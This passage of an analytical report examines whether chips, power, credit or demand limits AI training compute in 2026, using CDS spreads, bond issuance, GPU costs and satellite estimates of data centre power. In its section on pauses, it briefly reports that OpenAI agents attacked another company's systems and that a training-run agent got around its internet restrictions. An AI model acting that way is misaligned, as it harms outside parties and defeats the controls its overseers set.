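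To break even, the seller needs a premium equal to the expected yearly loss, which is the yearly default rate multiplied by the share of the debt that creditors lose. If they recover a share R, they lose 1 − R, so a premium of s implies a yearly default rate of s ÷ (1 − R). Over five years, this gives approximately:

default probability = 1 − exp(−5s ÷ (1 − R))

Traders often assume that R is 40%. With that value, the result for CoreWeave is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.1314 ÷ 0.6), or 67%. The table uses CDS premiums from *KI-Schulden* (2026) and shows how much the result depends on R.

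| Borrower | CDS premium, 20–25 November 2026 | Probability if R = 40% | If R = 20% | If R = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 67% | 56% | 81% |
| SoftBank | 501 | 34% | 27% | 47% |
| Oracle | 356 | 26% | 20% | 36% |
| Alphabet | 94 | 8% | 6% | 11% |

Published default probabilities come from different models, so comparing them can be misleading, and it is safer to compare the premiums themselves. S&P Global Market Intelligence put CoreWeave's probability at 64% in mid-October, according to Cabot Wealth, and a Reuters-based estimate was 68% in late November, a rise of four points. The formula gives only 57% for the October premium of about 1,000 basis points, so using it for both dates shows a rise of ten points.

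These percentages are not forecasts, because sellers of protection also want to earn something for taking the risk, especially when several AI borrowers could fail at once. If half of Alphabet's premium were a reward of this kind, its implied default probability would be less than 4%. Trading in CDS on a single company is also thin, so a few deals can move the price. A bank that has lent heavily to data centres may buy protection just to limit its exposure, which raises the premium even if the borrower's finances haven't changed.

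On 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in October 2031 fell to 74 cents on the dollar, for a yield of 17.91%. Government bonds yielded about 5%, so the spread was roughly 13 percentage points. That is almost the same as CoreWeave's CDS premium, so a few odd CDS trades are unlikely to explain the premium.

### CDS premiums from late 2025 to November 2026

The mid-October figures below come from a Reuters report published by KSL, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, and the early November figures come from Cabot Wealth. The 2025 values are estimates based on Cabot Wealth's statements that Oracle's premium had more than tripled in a year and Alphabet's had nearly tripled.

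| Date | CoreWeave | SoftBank | Oracle | Meta | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early November 2025 | – | – | Under 100 | – | Just over 30 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Over 1,000 | 424 | 288 | – | – |
| Late October to early November 2026 | Over 1,000 | – | 292 | 119 | 92 |
| 20–25 November 2026 | 1,314 | 501 | 356 | – | 94 |

Oracle's premium rose 24% between mid-October and late November, and SoftBank's rose 18%, while Alphabet's barely moved in November. Lenders were evidently becoming more worried about the weaker borrowers in particular.

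Several sources report Oracle's 356 basis points, but they do not independently confirm the figure. *KI-Schulden* attributes it to Reuters, while HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*, a summary of a Business Insider Japan article, attributes it to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Reuters took its October figure for Oracle from S&P, so both probably rely on the same data.

Oracle's CDS premium and share price both showed stress on 25 November, when the premium reached 356 and the shares hit a one-year low of $99.34. The shares recovered to $107.13 by the end of the week. Some commentators treat CDS as an earlier warning than share prices, and *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* contrasts the record premiums with the best week for shares since 2022. For Oracle, at least, that contrast comes mostly from comparing different dates.

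### Was Oracle's rise in 2025 a false alarm?

In autumn 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle sold nearly $90 billion of bonds in under three months, more than in the previous 40 months, according to Mint's *Flood of AI bonds adds to pressure on markets*. Bond prices slipped and the cost of insuring against default rose. The Edge Singapore reported in December that the Bank of England had cited Oracle's CDS premium as a warning sign.

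Money did not limit AI spending in 2026. CNA's *Jitters over AI spending set to grow*, from November 2025, included a forecast that AI capital spending would reach $600 billion by 2027. A year later, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Hyperscalers also sold more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

The warning about Oracle itself was better founded. In July 2026, about eight months after the warning, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. In October, the company promised investors that its gross debt would grow by only $10 billion through fiscal 2030. By 2 November, it had raised all the new financing it had allowed itself for that period, according to *Oracle Anleihen*.

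But Oracle was still building. It spent $28.5 billion on capex in its latest reported quarter, $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in. On 20 November it said its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. If that is true, the 356 basis points make little difference to the computing OpenAI will get under that contract, and the added cost would affect the next one instead. But Oracle has an obvious reason to reassure investors, so its next few quarterly reports will be a better guide.

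### When lenders refuse instead of charging more

The amount borrowed can reveal a shortage of credit that spreads do not, because a spread exists only for money that someone is willing to lend. Insurers and funds often limit how much of one borrower's debt they hold, and once they reach that limit, they won't lend more even at a higher interest rate. A lender may also turn down a high rate because the extra interest makes default more likely.

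QTS tried to borrow about $800 million in autumn 2026 and had to settle for about $300 million. According to *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, some investors wanted a higher yield, and others could not take much more QTS debt because the company had already used the private placement market several times. Blackstone refused to pay more, partly because a higher yield would have set a benchmark for its other borrowing. The published spread of 2.45 percentage points is therefore the price of the smaller deal, and borrowing the full $800 million would have cost more.

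QTS wanted to raise all $800 million from private placement investors, but they bought only $100 million. Another $200 million was to come from a bank loan. The $800 million was meant to refinance existing bank debt, which can stay in place, so the failed sale did not stop any construction.

Bloomberg's report shows only that one company, QTS, had nearly exhausted a fairly small market with just over $200 billion in annual sales. QTS had also sold $8.5 billion of project bonds elsewhere since April. The report does not prove that even the industry's best borrowers had run out of lenders, as claimed by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that reposted the story with commentary.

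Comparing the amount sought with the amount raised is a simple way to track refusals:

| Borrower | Sought | Raised | Likely effect on building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, October | $25 billion | $25 billion | None |
| SpaceX, November | $40 billion | $32 billion | Fewer chips, if it finds no other money |
| QTS, November | $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion | None at first |
| SB Energy, share sale | Not public | Nothing yet | Possible delays in Ohio |

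SpaceX's plan and result come from different reports, which probably describe the same deal. Issuance statistics rarely include withdrawn sales, like SB Energy's, so an analyst has to keep a separate list of them.

Large order books are weaker evidence that money is plentiful, because investors ask for more bonds than they expect to get, as developers do in grid queues. Meta received $125 billion of orders for $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom With Its Record-Breaking Bond Sale*. Some of those bonds fell in price within weeks, which would have been unlikely if investors had wanted four times as many.

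### The fall in issuance between June and September

New AI-related debt fell 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley. Large technology companies borrowed about $306 billion in the American investment-grade bond market from January to August, but nothing in September. 聯合新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減* reports these figures without naming the newspaper they came from, but SBS's *'빚투 폭증' 우려에 9월 AI 관련 부채조달액 절반 뚝* attributes them to the *Financial Times* of 12 October.

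One article says a planned $60 billion financing involves Broadcom and Anthropic, while the other says it involves Broadcom and OpenAI. At least one of them must have miscopied the original *Financial Times* report, so analysts should check such details there.

A fall in issuance can mean that lenders are refusing or that borrowers already have enough money. Morgan Stanley attributed the fall mainly to earlier oversupply, but also to investors' doubts about returns and political opposition to data centres. From 29 October, hyperscalers raised about $66.9 billion in five deals within two weeks, according to *Microsoft Anleihe* (2026), nearly three times Morgan Stanley's September figure for all AI debt. This suggests that the strongest companies had only paused their borrowing.

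Weaker borrowers may not have recovered. Freedom Bunker says sales of junk-rated data centre bonds, which had been weekly in the summer, stopped at the end of September and had not resumed by mid-November. If a better source confirms this, it would be strong evidence that smaller developers cannot get money.

Issuance totals also vary by source. Protos gives $214 billion of hyperscaler borrowing by early November 2026. Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia's *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* gives $313 billion for investment-grade bonds from hyperscalers and data centre developers. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026) reports two counts of AI-related debt, $466 billion to September from Morgan Stanley and $489 billion from Goldman Sachs, although Goldman's stops in July. Switching between these series could make issuance appear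 to boom or collapse when it had not.

### What a higher rate adds to an hour of GPU time

The earlier breakdown of rental prices charged interest on an average of $52,000 per GPU, half the initial investment. On that basis:

interest per GPU-hour = interest rate × $52,000 ÷ 8,760 hours

Each percentage point of interest adds about 6 cents an hour. With interest-only debt it adds 12 cents, because the owner pays interest on the full amount throughout. The table adds interest to the other costs in that breakdown, which total $2.04 an hour. Its last column shows how many GPUs the same yearly payment would fund on a five-year loan.

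| Borrower | Rate | Interest per GPU-hour | Total cost per GPU-hour | GPUs funded, Microsoft = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.15% | $0.37 | $2.41 | 100 |
| Meta | 7.35% | $0.44 | $2.48 | 97 |
| Oracle | 8.65% | $0.51 | $2.55 | 94 |
| CoreWeave | 17.91% | $1.06 | $3.10 | 75 |

*Microsoft Anleihe* lists the first three rates, which are coupons on 20-year bonds. CoreWeave's rate is the market yield on its 2031 bonds, and loans secured on its GPUs would probably cost less. Even at the bond yield, CoreWeave's total is well below the $5.23 per GPU-hour in IREN's five-year contract. While rents stay that high, expensive debt reduces profit but rarely makes a new cluster unprofitable.

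A rise in the market yield also takes time to raise a borrower's costs. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 on average debt of about $41 billion, or roughly 8% a year. It has to repay or refinance $10.6 billion by the end of 2027. Refinancing it all at 18% would add about $1.1 billion a year, almost a third of its current interest bill. In the second quarter, interest already equaled about a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue.

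### One weak borrower or a shortage for everyone

Part of the interest AI companies pay on their debt has nothing to do with AI. AFP's *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026) reports that even Meta has had to offer more than 7%, a rate it says was unthinkable for such a company not long ago. But the US government was paying over 5.3% on ten-year bonds at the time, so most of Meta's rate reflected the general level of interest rates.

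The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites war in the Middle East, energy prices and worries about public debt as reasons for the rise in general interest rates. It adds that demand for capital from AI investment may also be pushing up rates worldwide, so the general rise is not completely separate from AI investment.

Analysts can separate the effect of general interest rates from that of a borrower's credit risk by comparing changes over the same period. Ten-year government yields fell from over 5.3% in early October to about 5.05% in early December. Oracle's CDS premium rose by almost a quarter between mid-October and late November, so general rates cannot explain the increase.

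The next step is to compare AI borrowers with each other and with similar companies outside AI. CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US credit market* reported in September that companies rated just below investment grade paid about 9% to 10%, and weaker ones up to 15%. CoreWeave's yield was higher still, at nearly 18% in November. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* account of CoreWeave's particular weakness, which is that it leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for shorter periods, so it could be left paying for empty buildings.

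If credit is short for everyone, even the strongest companies should pay more to borrow, and there were mild signs of this. Smith and colleagues report that Microsoft, which has the highest possible rating, paid more for long-term debt than the lower-rated Procter & Gamble. Microsoft is very unlikely to default, so investors probably wanted extra yield because they already held so much AI debt. If Freedom Bunker quotes it correctly, Barclays found that AI bonds yielded about 44 basis points more than the investment-grade index, whereas a year earlier they yielded 10 basis points less than the index.

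For Microsoft, then, money was a little more expensive but not scarce. The fund manager Jack Janasiewicz told Smith and colleagues that the bond market was open, "but not for everybody". At the other extreme, Parekh reports that Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW of planned capacity. The roughly $200 billion shortfall could limit the training runs of any developer that depends on Nebius, unless a richer company takes over the sites or buys the chips instead.

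Power problems can also look like a shortage of money. 聯合新聞網 reports that a force majeure notice from Oracle put more pressure on $18 billion of loans for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus with the delayed gas pipeline. An analyst who saw only the price of the debt might conclude that money was the binding constraint, but a working gas pipeline would help both the site and its lenders more than extra funding would. It is therefore worth checking whether the borrower's buildings are on schedule before blaming finance.

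Central banks can see some of the debt that bond statistics leave out. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and expects AI financing needs to grow again in 2027. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), citing the same Bank of England document, reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about data centre deals. The bank found that spillovers to other markets had been limited so far, but it assesses risks to the financial system, which could remain stable even if every neocloud lost access to new loans.

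### Answers to the five questions

The leads below assume that new debt pays for servers within months and for buildings over one to three years.

| Question | CDS and bond spreads | Issuance totals | Failed or reduced sales | Share sales | Central bank reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | Up to a day | About two weeks after each month | Days, if reporters find out | Days | Months, as reports appear twice a year |
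| Lead over training compute | Six months to three years, if lenders later refuse | Six months to three years | Six months to three years | A year or more | Uncertain |
| False alarms | Oracle in late 2025 | September 2026, for the strongest borrowers | QTS, which was refinancing old debt | Sales meant to protect a rating or the founder's control | Warnings that precede years of growth |
| Frontier training or all computing? | The whole company | All AI investment, with varying definitions | One project or company | The whole company | The whole financial system |
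| Who can distort it? | Traders in a thin market, and banks that hedge | Banks that choose what counts as AI debt | Borrowers that refuse to pay more, and sites that exaggerate | Companies that sell when their shares are expensive | Central banks, to a small extent |
| Timeliness | High | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Reliability for scarcity of money | Medium | Medium, if a fall lasts several months | High, if several borrowers fail | Medium | Medium |
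| Reliability for which input binds | Low | Low | Medium, if the lenders' reasons are known | Low | Low |

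## Checking the signals against what is built and trained

An analyst can call a signal a false alarm only after seeing what happened next to data centre capacity in operation or to the compute used in the largest training runs. Outsiders can estimate operating capacity fairly well. Training compute is what a binding constraint limits, but the leading developers seldom publish it.

### Measuring a data centre from above

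AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need rows of chillers or cooling towers outside the buildings, where satellites can photograph them. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers count the units, estimate from product specifications how much heat each can remove, and calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the capacity available to computing equipment. Total facility power, which also includes cooling, is about 1.2 times IT power at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. If Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it uses that instead, because the result is more reliable.

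Permits and company statements provide a check on power estimates. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the permit. But the estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI first got 1.5 GW for a single building at Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and its opening dates to be within six months.

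It is hard to tell from satellite images when a data center starts running, because they don't show whether the machines under the roof are on. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. On that assumption, a finished roof gives about five months' notice of new capacity, so satellite images can serve as a leading indicator as well as a check.

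By November 2026 the database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 78%. It includes planned sites only if construction has started, so it misses most cancelled projects.

Independent estimates are useful because companies can claim capacity before they have built it. In early 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a site in Memphis built by his company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

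### A record that doubles every ten months

The ten-month doubling time mentioned earlier comes from a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis of the IT power of the largest AI data centre. It amounts to 2.3-fold growth a year.

| Date | Record holder | IT power, MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | 398 |
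| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It matches the September projection to the megawatt, so it may be the same projection repeated after the planned date passed, without a new image to confirm it.

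The trend is based on the first six records, and its doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 13 months. Expansions due by early 2027 roughly fit the trend, but the three sites that should set records in 2028 would have only about half the power it predicts. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. A fast builder could still add another site to the list, since Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months.

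Even a real slowdown would take time to detect. A single estimate of the largest site's power is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If growth fell from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than nine months for the largest site to fall that far below the old trend. Credit spreads and rents react much sooner, so the power record is better for checking those signals than for replacing them.

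Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The record computing capacity for a single site doubled every seven months up to June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Comparing computing capacity with power can also help to identify a constraint, because a shortage of advanced chips should reduce the computing a site gets from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in China at 7% of Colossus 2's. Horinger already had about 16% of Colossus 2's power in February 2026, so it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt.

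### Promised dates and actual ones

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when several American sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power. The table compares three of those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, converted from IT power using the factors of 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Forecast | Passed 1 GW | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | Between 9 February and 23 March | Up to two months |
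| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June | Two to four months |
| OpenAI, Abilene (Texas) | July 2026 | By early November | At most four months |

Each delay is within the six-month margin for a single date, so no single delay means much. Fairwater's delay is longer. Its first phase opened around April 2026, about a month after the forecast, but Epoch AI now expects the whole site to be finished in the second quarter of 2028 instead of September 2027.

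Industry-wide surveys suggest more delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects with 16 GW due in 2026 and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Since a typical site takes 12 to 18 months to build, over two thirds of the year's planned capacity could be late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a similar satellite study by SynMax, whose conclusions the companies deny.

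The largest sites have probably kept to schedule better than the average project. This is partly because their owners can pay for scarce equipment, and partly because Epoch AI tracks only projects that have a good chance of completion. A count of late projects is therefore a poor guide to next year's largest training run, which may need only one or two sites to open on time.

The analyst also has to check who will use a site. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, and The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI backs away from Texas data centre expansion amid financing strain* (2026) attributes the decision to financing and uncertain demand forecasts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the capacity to other locations and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Total construction at Abilene therefore hardly changed, and if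 financing was the problem, it was a problem for OpenAI or Oracle.

### Estimating the training runs themselves

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a training run in three ways. They can multiply the number of GPUs by their speed, efficiency and running time, as in the Llama example at the start. They can also work from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁵.

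The third method estimates compute from spending. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate what OpenAI spent on research computing from 2018 to 2025. They then converted dollars to FLOP, which they admit involves guesswork about the GPUs, their prices and how fully OpenAI used them.

None of these methods works well for a closed model whose developer discloses neither its size nor its hardware. In June 2026, *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 as the second largest, at 4 × 10²⁶. The list had no 2026 flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and there seems to be no public estimate for any of them. Capacity is therefore better measured for 2026 than the size of training runs,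 but it only limits how large a run could be.

If SpaceXAI trained a model on all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at the speed and efficiency of Llama's H100s, the run would reach 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost eight times Grok 4's training compute. The real figure is likely to be much lower because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

Smaller training runs don't prove that a constraint has tightened. On the same list, GPT-5 was trained with only about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. The supply of chips and power grew in between, so OpenAI evidently chose to use its compute differently.

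### How a run can grow when supply does not

Developers divide their GPUs among large training runs, smaller experiments and inference, but none of the leading ones publishes a current breakdown. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training accounts for about a third of AI power use, but their figure covers the whole industry. Whitfill and colleagues combine training with experiments and leave out inference, so their series cannot show whether OpenAI is moving GPUs from one use to another.

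Such a move can hide a shortage. Suppose a company has a million GPUs and uses 100,000 for its largest run. Supply is so tight that it can add only 100,000 in a year. It can still assign 400,000 to the next run, which will be four times as large if it lasts as long. That leaves 700,000 GPUs for experiments and customers instead of 900,000. At the $5.23 per GPU-hour in IREN's contract, the 200,000 GPUs taken from other work could have earned $2.5 billion over 100 days.

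In this example, an analyst would see high GPU rents followed by a much larger training run, and might wrongly treat the high rents as a false alarm. The shortage would show up elsewhere, such as in stricter usage limits for customers or deals to rent more capacity. Anthropic has used Colossus 2, which belongs to a competitor, since June 2026. That looks like the kind of costly bypass that analysts look for in growth diagnostics, though the rent is not public.

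A company can only do this for so long. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, while training runs could grow fivefold for another one or two years by taking a larger share. If the largest run starts with 10% of the stock, its share would rise as follows:

| Years from now | Share if the stock grows 2.2-fold a year | Share if it grows 3.1-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
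| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 52% | 26% |
| 3 | Over 100% | 42% |
| 4 | – | 68% |
| 5 | – | Over 100% |

The second scenario corrects Epoch AI's estimate for the fact that a dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI derived the 2.2 only from the growth in OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion to $13 billion in a year. The records for power and computing capacity imply that computing per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of chips per watt has barely changed, so computing per dollar should grow at about the same rate. Multiplying 2.2 by 1.4 gives about 3.1. Higher memory prices will have cancelled some of the gain in computing per dollar in 2026, so the true figure is probably between those in the two columns.

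### Do longer construction times slow growth?

The same article by Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer.

| Investment | What it requires | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | One to two years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | Two to three years |
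| $300 billion | A new chip factory | Four to five years |

Epoch AI expects investors to build in steps and wait for the results of each before paying for the next, because returns are so uncertain. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, so a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

Sites completed since then support the first half of the argument. xAI built the first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Colossus 2 took about 470 days to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million. Colossus 2 therefore took 11 or 12 months longer to reach 11 times the computing power, almost exactly as Epoch AI's rule predicts. But this comparison covers only two sites built by one company. OpenAI's Abilene site took about two and a half years to reach a similar size, so differences between builders can matter more than scale.

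The idea that investors will wait for each cluster to open before starting the next has less support. Suppose each cluster is ten times larger than the last, and the lead times are one, two, three and four years. If investors wait, the four clusters open after 1, 3, 6 and 10 years. If they start a new one every year, the four open after 1, 3, 5 and 7 years. Growth slows in both cases, but it keeps slowing only if investors wait.

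So far developers have behaved more like the second case. In April 2026, when only half of Abilene was running, work had already begun at OpenAI's six other American sites. The records for power and computing capacity also stayed on trend through mid-2026. The first real test will come in 2028, when most of those six sites are due. OpenAI projected in 2025 that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, if computing rather than research labour limits progress, this slowdown would mean that AI able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

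### Bans, labour, weak demand and pauses

Training can also fall short of the trend for reasons other than chips, power or money. Each would leave a different pattern in the signals:

| Cause | Construction | GPU rents | Most useful sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local bans and refused permits | Fewer new starts, while existing sites continue | Rise after a year or more | Refusals where power and finance are available |
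| Shortage of construction workers | Buildings stay unfinished for longer | Rise | Delays at funded sites that have permits and equipment |
| Weak demand | Developers cancel later phases | Fall | Empty halls and idle GPUs |
| Deliberate pause | No change | Little change, or a slight fall | A statement by the developer |

Local opposition grew quickly in 2026. Authorities had taken moratorium actions against 400 data centres since January, compared with 45 in the previous three years, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that JP Morgan cited and Mint reported. The *Financial Times* counted only 47 large projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked, so most of these actions had probably not yet stopped a large site. JP Morgan considers construction from 2028 onwards the most exposed. Bans are easy to mistake for a power shortage, especially when officials act through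 the grid, as in the Texas audit. But a developer can avoid a town's ban, unlike a regional power shortage, by moving the project to the next county.

A shortage of workers is harder to identify because companies usually mention it together with other causes. Tom's Hardware reports that several sites Oracle is building for OpenAI slipped from 2027 to 2028 because of a lack of skilled labour and "materials", which could mean anything from steel to transformers. The size of the projects did not change, so the delay seems to come from these shortages rather than a loss of funding or demand.

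Morgan Stanley, also cited by Mint, found that 35% to 50% of planned AI capacity faced delays or opposition, mainly because of problems with the grid, equipment, local politics and labour rather than a lack of capital. But physical delays can create a shortage of capital. If the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027, an extra three months between paying for equipment and earning from it would tie up another $250 billion. Musk gave a similar warning in November.

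Weak demand is the easiest of the four to rule out for late 2026, because rents were high and very few halls were vacant. It could still affect individual companies, as the Abilene expansion suggests.

None of the supply signals shows a deliberate pause. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks after its agents had attacked another company's systems. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this pause also covered evaluation and inference with tools. OpenAI already had the chips, power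 and money for this work, so adding more would not have produced a larger run.

A short pause barely shows in the outcome data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves it 6% below trend. Even if outsiders could estimate training compute as accurately as they estimate data centre power, a pause would have to last about two and a half months before its effect exceeded the usual estimation error. For shorter pauses, analysts depend on the developer to announce them.

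## Combining the signals into a judgment

A combination of signals can rule out explanations that a single signal leaves open, because each signal has several possible causes and different signals seldom share all of them. In autumn 2026, an analyst could have defended almost any view of the binding constraint by picking one signal. Turbine order books suggested a shortage of power, memory prices suggested a shortage of chips, and CoreWeave's bonds suggested a shortage of money.

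### The pattern each limit should leave

The table gives the expected movement of each signal when one limit binds and the others do not.

| Signal | Chips | Power | Money for new sites | Weak demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rents on installed GPUs | Rise | Rise | Stay high | Fall |
| Uninstalled GPUs | Scarce, and expensive second-hand | Pile up at buyers who still want them | Go to buyers with cash | Pile up at sellers, who cut prices |
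| Orders for chips and memory | Rise, with longer waits | Hold, then slip to later dates | Fall among companies that borrow | Fall |
| Grid agreements | Little change | Waits lengthen and opening dates slip | Developers sign but cannot pay for the site | Developers withdraw |
| Turbine down payments | Little change | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| Capex guidance | Spending moves to later quarters | Spending moves later, with more for buildings | Cuts, outside partners, promises about cash flow | Cuts and talk of pacing |
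| Credit | Little change | Worse for late projects | Many borrowers get less than they sought | Higher spreads, but few would-be borrowers |
| Vacant powered halls | Some | Almost none | Few | Many |

GPU rents and equipment orders are the most useful pair of signals. If lenders stop funding new sites, fewer GPUs come into service, so rents on installed GPUs stay high while orders for new equipment weaken. If customers lose interest, both fall. When both rise, the limit is more likely to be chips or power, and the price of uninstalled GPUs helps to show which. Falling rents with rising orders usually mean that new supply is catching up with demand.

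The money column covers the case where the companies building the sites are short of funds. If the AI developers who rent the GPUs run short instead, they rent less, and this looks like weak demand. The main clue that money is the real constraint is then failed fundraising by those developers.

The signals also react at different speeds. Lenders can refuse a loan today, but the lost GPU orders may not reduce a chipmaker's sales for two quarters. For the first few months, a shortage of money may be visible only in credit markets.

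### Six steps to a probability

1. Fix the question. "What limits AI?" has no answer, but "what limits American neocloud clusters due to open in 2028?" does. For a Chinese developer barred from buying the best GPUs, the answer may be chips in the same month.
2. Read the signals. Record each value with its date and original source, and correct for known distortions such as Microsoft's lease accounting or the Texas audit.
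3. Apply the four tests from growth diagnostics (high shadow price, easing raises output, costly bypass, low users thrive).
4. Try to rule out the other limits. For each one, ask whether more of that input alone would allow a larger run.
5. Give each limit a probability, including weak demand, so that the total is 100%.
6. Name the observations that would change those numbers, and the dates when they are due.

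Double counting distorts the estimate most in step 5. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that money is the binding constraint, then sees a signal that is three times as likely if money is the constraint than if it isn't. The odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A second independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 75%. But Oracle's CDS premium and its share price react to the same news, so after counting one, the other should barely move the estimate.

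News reports can also share a source. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) and the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekâ elektriğe takıldı* both repeat Morgan Stanley's projection of a large power shortfall, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

### Why growth rates alone mislead

A dashboard made for a Stanford course uses a much simpler method. It lists yearly growth rates for chip production (45%), network speed (35%), memory bandwidth (28%) and energy capacity (15%), and identifies the slowest, energy, as the binding constraint.

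The smallest growth rate need not belong to the smallest input. Suppose a country has enough chips for one million GPUs and enough power for two million. If chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, power grows more slowly throughout but does not bind for the first three years:

years until power binds = ln(2) ÷ ln(1.45 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 3

The dashboard also mixes units, measuring chips by the computing they can do and energy by power capacity, even though each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing every year. After correcting for this, the computing that energy can support grows 61% a year, and the same rule would identify memory bandwidth as the binding constraint instead. But memory bandwidth is a property of each chip, so its growth rate is weak evidence of how many chips a company can get.

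The dashboard leaves out money. Its demand figure is also odd, because it defines demand as computing consumed and shows it growing by 310% a year. Nobody can consume more computing than exists, so consumption cannot outgrow supply for long.

Its creators call it "a pedagogical toy, not a forecasting model" and list several simplifications, including treating the inputs as independent. Growth rates still help predict the next constraint, as long as the analyst starts from the current amounts.

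### The record on earlier shifts

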